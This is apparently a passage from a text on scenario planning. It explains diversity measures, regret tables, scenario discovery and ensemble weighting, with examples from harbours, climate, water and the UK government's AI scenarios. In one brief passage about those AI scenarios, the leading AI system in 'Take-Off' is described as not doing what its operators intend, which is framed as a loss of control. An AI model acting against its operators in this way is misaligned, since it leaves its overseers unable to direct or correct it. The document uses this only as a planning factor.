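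A shortened scenario should keep the reasons behind its numbers. Lempert reports Parson's 2008 observation that when a project combines stories with computer simulations, the stories often fade away and only the figures remain. Readers then tend to treat the figures as more certain than the people who produced them did. For the harbour board, a summary with only "steamers carry 60% of freight in 1880" would leave out the engine, the contracts and the rival harbour, which the board needs to know about to decide when to build.

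## Measuring how far apart the scenarios are

A writer who has reduced each scenario to a few factors can compare the scenarios partly by arithmetic. The comparison can show that two scenarios with different titles are nearly the same, or that the set leaves out a kind of future. But someone still has to decide which factors to include and how much weight to give each one.

### Distance, coverage and redundancy

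The distance between two scenarios is the weighted sum of their differences on each factor:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_j w_j\,|a_j-b_j|$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the states of factor $j$ in scenarios $a$ and $b$, and $w_j$ is the weight the adviser gives that factor. If every factor has two states and a weight of 1, the distance is the number of factors on which the scenarios differ. For the invented harbour board, a scenario with growing trade, steam freight and many coaling stations is at distance 2 from one with growing trade, sail freight and few stations.

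Three measures describe a whole set:

- The smallest distance between any two scenarios, which warns of near-duplicates.
- The average distance over all pairs.
- The coverage gap. For each consistent future, the adviser finds the nearest scenario in the set, and the gap is the largest of these distances. A small gap means good coverage.

Suppose there are three factors, each with two states written as 0 and 1, and all eight combinations are consistent. Here are three possible sets of four scenarios:

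| Set | Smallest distance | Average distance | Coverage gap | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No pair of states |
| 000, 001, 110, 111 | 1 | 2 | 1 | The first two factors always match |
| 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | The first factor never varies |

The first set is the best of the three. The second has the same average distance but consists of two pairs of near-duplicates, so an adviser should check the smallest distance as well as the average.

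The coverage gap is the same for all three sets, even though the last one never varies the first factor. Every future it leaves out differs from an included scenario by only one factor, but that factor may be the most important. For example, both Randstad 2040 scenarios assumed high economic growth, and a low-growth version of either would have differed by only one factor. A useful separate check is therefore whether every pair of states occurs somewhere in the set. The first set passes this check because any two factors appear in all four of their combinations.

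Consistency can rule out the best-spread set. Suppose the three digits represent trade, freight and coaling stations, with 0 for growing trade, steam freight and many stations. Then 101 means stagnant trade, steam freight and few stations. The harbour board's adviser has already rejected steam freight with few stations because steamers need coal. The only other set of four with every pair 2 apart is 111, 100, 010 and 001, and 001 also combines steam freight with few stations.

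Among the six combinations that remain, no two are farther apart than 000 (growing trade, steam, many stations) and 111 (stagnant trade, sail, few stations), which differ on all three factors. Each of the other four differs from one of them by a single factor. This pair would still serve the board badly, because its docks pay in 000 and not in 111, and the board cannot tell whether trade or steam makes the difference. Adding 011 (growing trade, sail, few stations) solves this because it is only 1 away from 111. The two differ only in trade, so trade must explain why the docks pay in 011 and not in 111.

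So a small distance does not prove that a scenario is redundant. A scenario is redundant if it adds nothing to the advice, and the adviser can test this by removing it and checking whether any recommendation changes.

### Searching for the most diverse set

Scenario Diversity Analysis automates the search for a well-spread set of scenarios. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* to address conservatism, where all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, and imbalance, where a set arbitrarily mixes cautious and extreme scenarios. An unbalanced set may be worse than it looks, because readers can dismiss a single extreme scenario among several mild ones as an oddity.

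The method starts from a list of factors and their possible states, then searches the feasible combinations for the set whose members differ most from one another. Writers can still turn each combination into a story with its own logic. Carlsen and colleagues applied the method to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. But few sets written by people would be, so this is a mild criticism unless the shortfall is large or affects a decision.

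Experts chose the UK government's first AI scenarios by voting on a shortlist, and a search like this would have been easy to add. A computer could have ranked every possible set of five by diversity almost instantly, and the experts could then have chosen from the few most diverse sets.

However, searching for the greatest distance excludes moderate outcomes, which can matter a great deal, as the Paris Agreement did. On a scale from 1 to 5, four scenarios have the highest average distance when two score 1 and two score 5.

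Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that maximising distance can leave out some states, including ones that participants considered relevant and plausible. They propose instead a program that first keeps the most consistent combinations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. It then finds the smallest set of these that includes every state of every factor, while keeping the least consistent ones in the set as consistent as possible. They used the program to prepare scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

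Their example of an electricity company has six factors with three or four states each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Any set that includes every state needs at least four scenarios, because some factors have four states and each scenario can include only one of them. Requiring every state to appear protects minority views in a workshop, since no state that somebody proposed can be dropped unnoticed. But it doesn't guarantee that every pair of states appears together. The set 000 and 111 includes both states of all three factors, yet the harbour board couldn't use it to tell whether trade or steam made its docks profitable.

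Adding more scenarios fills such gaps but brings the scenarios closer together. With three two-way factors, four scenarios can all differ from one another on two factors, but any fifth will differ from three of them on only one. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, found the same tension when they applied diversity analysis to six major global sets. The sets did relatively well, but the classic ways of structuring them and the number of scenarios in each raised questions about how far a set can cover more futures without adding redundancy.

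The right trade-off depends on how the scenarios will be used. Redundancy hardly matters when a computer tests a policy against hundreds of similar futures, because extra runs take little effort. But if a minister reads four stories and one adds nothing, a quarter of the set is wasted.

### Distances between the UK government's AI scenarios

GO-Science gave each of its 2026 scenarios a score from 1 to 5 on six factors, which is enough to calculate all ten distances. With equal weights, they range from 8 to 17 out of a possible 24:

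| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| **Open Frontier** | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Augmented Growth** | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| **Transformation Economy** | – | – | – | 8 |

(The annex's lower access score for Slow Burn would change its four distances by one point each, but not which pairs are closest and farthest.)

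The average is 11.6. Two scenarios with random scores would be 9.6 apart on average, and the highest average possible for five scenarios on these scales is 14.4, with every score at 1 or 5. The set is therefore more diverse than chance would make it, but not made up only of extremes. It is also well balanced, since each factor contributes between 18 and 20 points to the total of 116 and both ends of every scale appear at least once.

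Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair. Both have high unemployment, rapid adoption and almost no international cooperation. A department planning retraining could reasonably ask whether it needs both, since in each only half the workers AI replaces find new jobs. A security department would keep both, because 3 of the 8 points come from security. AI systems generally do what their operators intend in Transformation Economy, while the leading system in Take-Off does not.

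A finance ministry would also need both scenarios, because they differ in economic growth. In Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce consumer spending, which cancels out almost all the growth expected from AI, and income tax revenue falls. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing fast despite mass unemployment. The distance does not reflect this difference, because economic growth is not one of the six factors.

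Which pair is closest also depends on how the team divided the factors. In 2023, adoption and job losses were a single factor. If each now counted for half, three pairs would tie at 7 points: Transformation Economy with Take-Off, and Slow Burn with both Open Frontier and Augmented Growth. Splitting a factor in two doubles its influence unless the adviser adjusts the weights. GO-Science separated the two for a good reason, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs, but that reason has no bearing on how much each should count in a distance.

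Equal steps on the scales may not matter equally either. On the capability scale, two points separate AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks from AI that beats experts at nearly all of them. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are also two points apart on the access scale, but in both scenarios AI is affordable and the gap between open and closed models has narrowed.

These figures also don't show which combinations are missing, such as high capability with low adoption. One such future scores 5 on capability, 1 on access, adoption and job losses, and 3 on the other two factors. It is 7 points from the nearest scenario, Slow Burn, and at least 12 from the other four.

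Slow Burn would be a misleading substitute, because 4 of those 7 points come from capability. Few people lose their jobs in either future, but in Slow Burn this is partly because AI still struggles with open-ended work. In the missing future, only restrictions stop AI from doing the work. If a government relaxed them, many people could lose their jobs quickly. An employment department that planned around Slow Burn would expect more time to prepare than it would have.

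The set has a similar gap at the top of the capability scale. Only Take-Off scores 5 on capability, and it scores 1 on security. Users can't compare a safe world with an unsafe one at that level of capability, so it is hard to tell which of Take-Off's problems come from capability and which from the loss of control.

When the health department decided to use only the last three scenarios, it lost every future in which AI progress slows and every one in which adoption is below 4. The average and smallest distances barely reflect this loss. The three scenarios are 10.7 apart on average, not far below the full set's 11.6, and the smallest distance is still 8.

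### Different causes, similar outcomes

The scores for the AI scenarios mix causes, such as capability, with outcomes, such as job losses. The four-box method uses only causes, and scenarios with very different causes can have similar outcomes.

*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Thomas Schelling's simulation of how cities become segregated. Two kinds of resident live on a grid. Each resident wants a minimum number of neighbours of its own kind and moves if it has too few. The researchers varied two inputs: how full the grid is and how many similar neighbours residents want. They measured two outcomes: the share of residents who are content and the number of separate neighbourhoods.

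In an earlier version in his doctoral thesis, Steinmann (2024), in *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty*, sets out how scenario search works:

1. Run the simulation many times, looking for the most extreme combinations of outcomes it can produce. These form the outer edge of what is possible in the model.
2. Rescale each outcome to run from 0 to 1, so that they count equally.
3. Try every group of four points on the edge, and choose the group with the greatest total distance between its members.

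He compared the results with those of three older methods, each of which also had to produce four scenarios:

| Method | How it chooses scenarios | Rank for distance | Share of the possible range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario search | The most distant outcomes on the edge | 1 | Just over 105% |
| Clustering | A typical outcome from each of four groups of simulation runs | 2 | About 40% |
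| Archetypes | Guesses at high and low outcomes, then a search for causes that would produce them | 3 | Almost 80%, or about 50% without an impossible scenario |
| Four-box matrix | The extremes of two causes | 4 | Less than 20% |

(The figure for scenario search exceeds 100% because straight lines between its four points enclose a small area outside the curved edge.)

The matrix did worst because three of its four scenarios produced very few content residents and few neighbourhoods, and two of them were almost identical. This is probably because different conditions can leave residents without enough similar neighbours. A nearly empty city has too few people, while residents of a crowded one may want more similar neighbours than they can find. By contrast, one of the archetypes described a city the model could not produce, with many small neighbourhoods and mostly content residents, and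 two others fell in gaps between the outcomes it could produce.

Scenario search won on distance and coverage, which is unsurprising because it maximises almost exactly what the comparison measures. It came third on plausibility, though the top three were close. The comparison used a single simple model and no human writers, who might have noticed that two stories were the same and changed one. Scenario search also adds up the distances between all the pairs, so it could in principle choose two pairs of near-duplicates, as in the second set of the small example.

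The four-box method builds scenarios by crossing the extremes of two causes. This does not guarantee four different outcomes, so an adviser who uses the method should compare the endings once the stories are written. Bruggink's energy scenarios pass this check because each of the four boxes led to a different investment project.

It can also be useful to look for different causes of the same outcome. Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, ran a model of the world economy without climate policy, using 432 combinations of assumptions about productivity, labour markets, fossil fuels, energy use and technology. They then searched for groups of causes that led to high emissions. After finding one group, the program marked it as uninteresting and searched again, which pushed it towards a different explanation each time.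 The results showed that high emissions were possible with either fast or slow growth in income per person.

Two scenarios with the same emissions but different causes may be redundant for a coastal authority deciding how high to build a sea wall. A government trying to reduce those emissions needs both, because a policy designed for a booming economy may not suit a poor one. Advisers should therefore measure how far apart scenarios are by comparing their outcomes when the user has to cope with a future, and their causes as well when the user hopes to change it.

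This kind of search only works with a simulation that includes the policy in question and represents the real system well enough. Steinmann acknowledges that a scenario his method rejects as implausible may still be possible in reality. For many transitions, such as a change in how people think about owning a car, no such simulation exists, and a workshop may be the only practical way to explore them.

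### Weighting large collections

Climate researchers face a different problem because they seldom choose their scenarios as a set. Teams submit whatever they have produced for their own projects, and a large project can contribute dozens of near-copies. A simple average then gives that project more weight than the others. The IPCC used to handle this case by case. For its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of some emissions statistics because they were almost identical.

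In 2026, Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, proposed a general rule. Each scenario gets a weight:

$$\text{weight}_i=\frac{R_i\,Q_i}{D_i}$$

$R$ is a score from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question, $Q$ is a similar score for quality, and $D$ measures how many other scenarios resemble this one. For a single variable, such as carbon dioxide emissions,

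$$D_i=1+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-S_{ik}^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the difference between scenarios $i$ and $k$ over time, and $\sigma$ sets how close two scenarios must be to count as similar. Suppose there are only two scenarios, both fully relevant and of perfect quality. If they are identical, $D$ is 2 and each gets a weight of one half, so together they count as one. If their difference equals $\sigma$, each gets about 0.73. At three times $\sigma$, they barely affect each other.

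Beath and colleagues based $\sigma$ on how much results differ between models running the same scenario. This gives them a standard for "similar" that doesn't depend on the collection itself, which the AI scores lack. They began with 15 variables in four groups, covering emissions, the economy, energy and measures to cut emissions. Some of these rose and fell together, so they used eight for their main results. This reduced the kind of double counting that happens when adoption and job losses are treated as separate factors.

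They tested the rule on the IPCC's latest collection. In the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the median date for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088. Only 50 of the 97 reach net zero this century, so the original median probably fell near the last of those 50 dates, where a small change in weights can move it a long way. Among the 50, the median moved by only three years, from 2071 to 2068. The net-zero date for carbon dioxide alone hardly changed.

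The adjustment's other effects were also modest. It reduced the influence of the largest projects, lowering an index of concentration by 11% for the 97 scenarios, and raised the median amount of carbon capture in 2070 by 13%. The date for net-zero greenhouse gases was still earlier under a range of other settings, but some results, such as those for natural gas, depended on the settings.

Weighting can't add missing scenarios, so if every team had assumed that batteries would stay poor, adjusting the weights would not have produced a scenario with good ones. Similar scenarios are not always redundant, since two different models that reach the same result may support each other. A scenario can also get a high weight just for being unusual. Beath and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to write scenarios at the edge of what is realistic, and that interested parties could choose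 weights to suit a preferred story. They want researchers to publish and justify their weights.

A high diversity weight means that few other scenarios resemble the one being weighted, not that the scenario is likely. Weighting is also of limited help with a small set meant for discussion. A minister would learn less from two similar scenarios than from two different ones, even if she gave each similar one half her attention, so it is better to replace one of them.

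### When a large distance does not matter

A set of scenarios can score well on every measure and still leave out the factor on which a policy depends. A table comparing the two Dutch transport stories on actors, travel habits and car ownership would show them to be far apart. An adviser would notice their shared assumption about batteries only if the table included batteries. Assumptions that all the writers share are the least likely to be included, because nobody thinks of them as uncertain.

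Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid scales and weights altogether by treating two scenarios as different if they end in different states on a selected set of factors. Their program returns one scenario for each ending it can reach. This works well when each ending matters, as with wars between particular countries. But a future with one more war counts as a separate scenario just as a future with four more does, so the number of scenarios is a poor measure of how widely they are spread. The analyst also still has to select the factors.

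The opposite mistake is to count differences that have no effect on the decision. Suppose the harbour board's adviser added a factor for whether British or American companies own most of the ships. Two scenarios that differed only in this would be 1 apart, the same as two that differed only in whether trade grows. Ships of the same size need the same depth of water whoever owns them, so ownership should have a weight of zero when the board is deciding on its docks. If the board later considers a contract with a British shipping line, ownership may become the most important factor in the table.

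*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (2018) therefore selects scenarios for their relevance to policy as well as their diversity. An adviser without a computer model can do a rough version of this by asking, for each factor, whether any of the options under consideration would do better or worse if it changed. If none would, the factor can stay in the story but should not count towards the distance.

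## Testing policies against the set and drawing advice

A scenario belongs in a set if including it could change the advice. To apply this decision test, the adviser scores every policy in every scenario, picks the policy that does best overall, and then chooses again with one scenario left out. If the choice stays the same, that scenario is redundant for this decision, however much it differs from the others.

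### A regret table

Suppose a ministry has to choose between policies A, B and C. Its adviser has written three scenarios and given each policy a score out of 10 in each one:

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Policy A is best in scenarios 1 and 2, and B is best in scenario 3. C is never the best, but it never does badly.

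Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario:

$$\text{regret}(p,s)=\max_q \text{score}(q,s)-\text{score}(p,s)$$

Here $p$ is the policy, $s$ is the scenario, and $q$ ranges over all the available policies. In scenario 3, B scores 10 and A scores 1, so A's regret is 9.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst regret in 1 and 2 | Worst regret in all three |
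|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | **0** | 9 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **3** |

A cautious ministry chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. With only scenarios 1 and 2, it would choose A. Adding scenario 3 changes the choice to C, so scenario 3 passes the decision test. Scenario 2 fails the test because removing it leaves the worst regrets at 9, 7 and 3, and the ministry still chooses C.

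Scenario 1 also looks redundant, since C still wins without it. But if the adviser removes both 1 and 2, only scenario 3 remains and B wins. So it is safer to remove one scenario and test the rest again before removing another.

A redundant scenario can become useful when the options change. Suppose an official proposes policy D, which scores 10, 2 and 10 in scenarios 1, 2 and 3. On scenarios 1 and 3 alone, D is the best choice, with no regret. But D has a regret of 7 in scenario 2, so C is still the safest policy across all three. Even if the minister never reads scenario 2, the adviser should therefore keep it on file.

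Scores like these are often rough guesses, so it helps to know how wrong they would have to be to change the result. A's score in scenario 3 would have to rise from 1 to 7 before A tied with C. Guivarch and colleagues call this kind of threshold a crossover point, where two or more options are equally good and the preferred one changes. If two experts disagree about whether A deserves a 1 or a 4, they don't need to settle the question, because C ranks above A with either score.

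Lempert reports a real case in which a dramatic scenario made no difference. Israel relied on imported coal for 75% of its electricity until 2004, and then found large gas fields off its coast. Analysts compared four strategies that combined domestic gas with imported liquefied gas in different orders and at different times. Before the Arab Spring, they tested what would happen if Egypt cut off its gas supplies to Israel, and found that the strategies ranked the same. The ranking depended mainly on how much imported liquefied gas cost compared with gas from Israel's deep-water fields. A scenario about the cut-off would have been very different from business as usual, but redundant for this choice. It could still have mattered for another decision, such as how much emergency fuel to store.

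### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

The decision test starts with scenarios somebody has already written. If there is a computer model of the system, analysts can instead start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails. The RAND Corporation developed this method, scenario discovery, in the early 2000s. It works as follows:

1. Simulate the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of conditions.
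2. Mark every run in which the policy misses its goal.
3. Use a program to find a simple description of the conditions behind the failures.
4. Report how well the description fits.

Two measures describe the fit:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{failures that fit the description}}{\text{all runs that fit the description}}$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{failures that fit the description}}{\text{all failures}}$$

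A density of 90% means that the policy fails in nine out of ten runs that fit the description, and a coverage of 90% means that the description accounts for nine out of ten failures. The coverage of a scenario set instead measures how well the set represents all consistent futures, including those in which the policy succeeds.

Lempert gives an example about American research on clean energy. The goal was to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a fixed level without too much cost to the economy. The analysts assumed three possible levels of progress for nuclear power and two for each of seven other groups of technologies, which makes $3 \times 2^7 = 384$ combinations. They ran a model for each one and marked the runs in which the cost exceeded a threshold. The program then offered three descriptions of the expensive runs:

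| Too little progress in | Runs that fit | Expensive runs among them | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | about 77 | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | about 62 | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | about 45 | 94% | 58% |

(Lempert reports the percentages. The numbers of runs follow from them and from the design of the experiment.)

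Each added condition raises the density and lowers the coverage. Lempert highlights the description with two conditions, a compromise between the others. But the first row gives a stronger result, because its coverage of 100% means that every expensive run had poor carbon capture. In this model, progress in carbon capture was enough to keep the cost below the threshold, whatever happened to wind, solar or nuclear power.

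A government might still not want to rely on carbon capture, which many of the old British energy scenarios expected too early. The second row can help it choose a fallback. About 65% of the runs were expensive when carbon capture and transport both made too little progress, compared with about 16% (15 of 96) when only carbon capture did. Research on cleaner transport would therefore be good insurance against slow progress in carbon capture.

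The analysts counted every combination once, whether it was likely or not, so these percentages are not probabilities. The analysts also varied only the technologies and did not involve federal officials, so the results leave out political obstacles and anything else that might make the transition expensive.

The program in this example uses the most common method for the third step. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes how the method starts with all the runs and removes thin slices so that failures make up a larger share of what remains. It then checks whether putting any slices back would improve the result. The final description is a set of simple ranges, such as "rainfall at least 10% lower", which are easy to explain to a minister.

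Simple ranges work less well when failure depends on how two conditions compare. The harbour board's coaling depot, for example, might lose money whenever coal is too expensive relative to freight rates, which can happen at many different combinations of the two prices. A single range for each price would either miss some failures or include many successes. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a method that can draw slanted boundaries for such cases and found that it did no better overall than the established ones. For now, an analyst who suspects this problem can give the program the ratio of the two prices as an additional condition.

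### Combining failure with diversity

Scenarios chosen only because a policy fails in them may all show similar failures, and a different policy may fail for different reasons. Choosing scenarios only for diversity can fill the set with differences that don't affect the decision.

In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues combine the two aims. They applied their method to plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. Computer models can produce far more climate scenarios for such plans than anyone can consider closely. The researchers introduced their selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection. They conclude that combining the two approaches gives planners a systematic and transparent way to choose scenarios. This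 is useful when several countries share a river and might suspect each other of picking scenarios that suit them.

*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* uses a two-step version of the idea. The first step keeps only scenarios in which every outcome is worse than its median. The second finds the most diverse group among them, using this measure:

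$$D=(1-w)\,d_{\min}+w\,d_{\text{mean}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\text{mean}}$ are the smallest and average distances between scenarios in the group, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Including the smallest distance penalises near-duplicates.

The first step is rather strict because it keeps only scenarios in which both outcomes are bad. It would discard a scenario in which an energy policy keeps emissions low but makes electricity unaffordable. The paper does not recommend the median as a general cut-off. An adviser could instead keep every scenario in which the policy misses at least one essential goal.

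A set of scenarios for policy advice also needs at least one future in which the existing plan works. Otherwise every extra precaution looks worthwhile, and nobody can see how much money it would waste if things went well.

### How much the choice of scenarios changes the answer

Advisers often sum up a policy's performance across a set of scenarios in one robustness score, such as its average result or its worst regret. Choosing different scenarios would change the scores but might not change the ranking of the policies.

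In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues tested this with a standard imaginary problem in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Cutting pollution costs money, but too much pollution can push the lake past a threshold. They compared 4,611 policies using 11 kinds of robustness score. Each scenario set contained between 20 and 100 scenarios, which were either clustered around four different futures, spread along a line from bad conditions to good ones, or spread evenly over all the possibilities.

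Robustness scores generally changed by more than 10% when the scenarios were spread differently. Changing the number of scenarios had less effect. But the policies' ranking usually stayed much the same, because a harsher set lowered the scores of good and bad policies alike.

The exceptions included some scores that measured the shape of the spread of results, such as whether it leaned towards high or low values. These could rank the policies quite differently from one set to another. Scores based on each policy's best case were also unreliable when the goal was to keep the lake below the threshold. In good enough conditions, nearly every policy kept it there all the time, so most policies tied and tiny changes reordered them.

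The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the policies two at a time. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. In the ministry's regret table, the policies rank A, C, B when only scenarios 1 and 2 are used, and C, B, A when scenario 3 is added. The added scenario reverses two of the three pairs and leaves only B and C in the same order, so $\tau$ is $(1-2)/3$, or about −0.33.

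So the reassuring result from the lake does not apply to a set of three or four stories. Even the smallest sets in the experiment had 20 scenarios, enough to include some good and some bad conditions. McPhail and colleagues also warn that their results are probably specific to the lake. They cite an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when the range was wide.

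The choice of scenarios may matter more when planners are still designing the options. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, studied how to manage a reservoir in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. They used a computer to search for robust solutions under different groups of climate scenarios, and the solutions differed in important ways. This is compatible with the lake experiment, which ranked a fixed list of policies, because advisers using different scenarios could rank existing plans in the same order and still design different new ones.

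### When one extreme scenario decides

In a worst-case test, a single extreme scenario can determine which policy is chosen. In the ministry's table, A is best in two of the three scenarios, but the ministry rejects it because of scenario 3. Geressu and colleagues point out that most robustness scores are sensitive to futures in which the system performs poorly, so a minority of unfavourable scenarios can strongly influence the result. Worst-case tests also give people with a stake in the outcome a reason to invent a frightening scenario.

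Regret is less vulnerable to this than a comparison of worst results. Imagine a fourth scenario so disastrous that A, B and C all score 1. Every policy would then have a worst score of 1, and a ministry comparing only worst scores could not choose between them. The regrets in that scenario would all be 0, so a ministry comparing regrets would still choose C. A catastrophe affects the regret test only if one policy would score better in it than another.

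Some scores give less weight to the extremes. McPhail and colleagues include one that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of a policy's best and worst results. In the ministry's table, A beats C under this rule only if the best result gets more than 75% of the weight, so even a fairly optimistic minister would choose C. A third score is the share of scenarios in which a policy performs acceptably.

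But averages and percentiles bring back the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose the adviser adds seven scenarios almost identical to scenario 1, making ten in all. With the original three, C's average score was higher than A's, at 7.7 to 6.7. With ten, A's is higher, at 9 to 7.9, even though nobody has learned anything new about the future. The worst-case regrets don't change. An adviser who prefers averages or percentiles therefore has to remove or reweight similar scenarios first. Even then, a 90th percentile means very little in a set of four.

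A better reply is to ask how likely the extreme scenario would have to be to justify the choice. Let $p$ be the probability of scenario 3, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected scores of A and C are

$$A: 9.5(1-p)+p \qquad C: 8(1-p)+7p$$

C is ahead if $p$ is between 20% and 60%, and B is ahead above 60%. The ministry only has to agree on whether the probability is above or below 20%, not on an exact figure. If everyone considers scenario 3 very unlikely, they have a good reason to choose A and accept the risk.

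The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, used this approach. Its 2005 plan, which did not consider climate change, was to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water by 2025. RAND later tested the plan in 200 simulations with six uncertain factors. Lempert reports that shortages were mainly a danger when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the agency captured at least 3% less of it as groundwater, and the recycling programme missed its targets. Preparing for this future would mean overspending if it never came. The analysts calculated that investing more in saving water would be worthwhile if the probability of this future was above 25%, and their best estimate was 30%.

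The two figures were too close to settle the matter, especially since the estimate relied partly on the judgement of staff and local people. The analysts and managers therefore designed new plans in which some later investments depended on what the agency observed in the meantime. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* treats such revision as a normal part of a process in which analysts look for a policy's weaknesses, decision-makers think of ways to address them, and the new version goes through the same tests.

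Discarding scenarios because they look extreme is also risky. An adviser who had removed the outlier on energy demand from the old British scenarios would have removed the most accurate one. Before dropping a scenario, an adviser should be able to name a step in it that cannot happen.

### From results to advice

Once the adviser knows how each measure performs in each scenario, most of the results fit one of four kinds of advice. Here they are for the invented harbour board of 1860, whose scenarios are growing trade under steam, growing trade under sail, and stagnant trade:

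| Advice | When it applies | Harbour board |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | The measure does acceptably well in every scenario | Repair the existing quay |
| Prepare | The measure works only in some scenarios and takes a long time | Buy land for a coaling depot and draw up plans |
| Watch for signs | The scenarios call for different choices later | Track orders for engines that burn less coal, and the growth of trade |
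| Keep options open | A decision today would rule out a measure that some scenarios need | Do not let anyone build on the depot site |

Deeper docks are not in the first row because they lose money if trade stagnates. The board should wait for signs of growth or deepen one dock at a time. Testing policies against scenarios that differ enough may leave few actions to take immediately, and those may be cheap and unexciting, but this is useful to know before borrowing money for a dock.

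Preparation is often the most valuable kind of advice, and a regret table can show why. Suppose these are the board's profits from the depot, in thousands of pounds:

| Choice | Steam takes over | Sail keeps the freight | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 8 | −5 | 5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Buy the land now and build when steam spreads | 6 | −1 | 2 |

Buying the land wastes a little money if steam never comes, and waiting to build the depot loses a little income if it does. But waiting is the safer choice only if the delay is short. If a rival harbour signs up the steamship owners first, the late depot may earn just 1 instead of 6. The worst regret from waiting then rises to 7, and building now becomes safer. The adviser therefore has to estimate how long each measure takes as well as whether it would work.

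The Israeli analysts reached similar advice by comparing regrets. They suggested investing in domestic gas and preparing to build facilities for importing liquefied gas, but not completing them. Ministers who disagreed strongly about energy policy could discuss this plan without first agreeing on future gas prices.

A sign is useful only if it differs between the scenarios and appears early enough to act on. In the two Dutch transport stories, for example, a minister would have learned less about which future was arriving from early car sales than from the number of cities testing alternatives to the car. The adviser should also write down in advance what the government will do when a sign appears. "Start building within a year if steamers make up 20% of arrivals" is better than "Monitor the growth of steam" because it commits the board to a specific action, triggered by a figure the harbour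 master can count.

### Policy mixes for German electricity

Real transitions involve many policies at once, and a policy that suits one route can hinder another. Rogge, Pfluger and Geels (2017) explore this for German electricity in *Transformative policy mixes in socio-technical scenarios*, using the same method, emissions target and two types of route as the British pair. Both scenarios close Germany's nuclear plants. Established companies lead Pathway A, in which most electricity in 2050 comes from offshore wind and from carbon-capture plants that burn biomass and lignite, a soft brown coal. Newcomers lead Pathway B, in which onshore wind, solar panels and gas replace coal.

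| Issue | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Germany and other EU states buy up emission permits to raise the price | The same, plus a German carbon tax that starts at €20 a tonne |
| Lignite regions | Public money supports regions that test carbon capture | Public money supports regions that give up lignite |
| New power lines | A task force negotiates routes and pays for underground cables or compensation | The same |
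| Saving electricity | A trading scheme for energy savings begins in ten trial regions and then goes national | The same scheme goes national sooner |
| Small investors | The government ends guaranteed prices for rooftop solar power | Guaranteed prices return for households, farmers and other small investors |
| Offshore wind | Germany keeps raising its target, to 50 gigawatts by 2050 | Support moves to European auctions, and German capacity stays at 6.5 gigawatts into the 2030s |
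| Experiments | The government mainly tests its own schemes | Local projects receive vouchers to try out new habits, and industry receives grants for radical inventions |

Rogge and colleagues warn against sorting the policies straight from the table, describing the scenarios as thought experiments rather than forecasts, robust strategies or recommendations. The power-line task force appears in both columns and guaranteed prices for small investors in only one, but it doesn't follow that the government should set up the task force now and leave the guaranteed prices until later. As in the British pair, the writers had to include policies that would reach the target. If a policy appears in both scenarios, the same three researchers found it plausible twice, which is weaker evidence than doing well in two independent tests.

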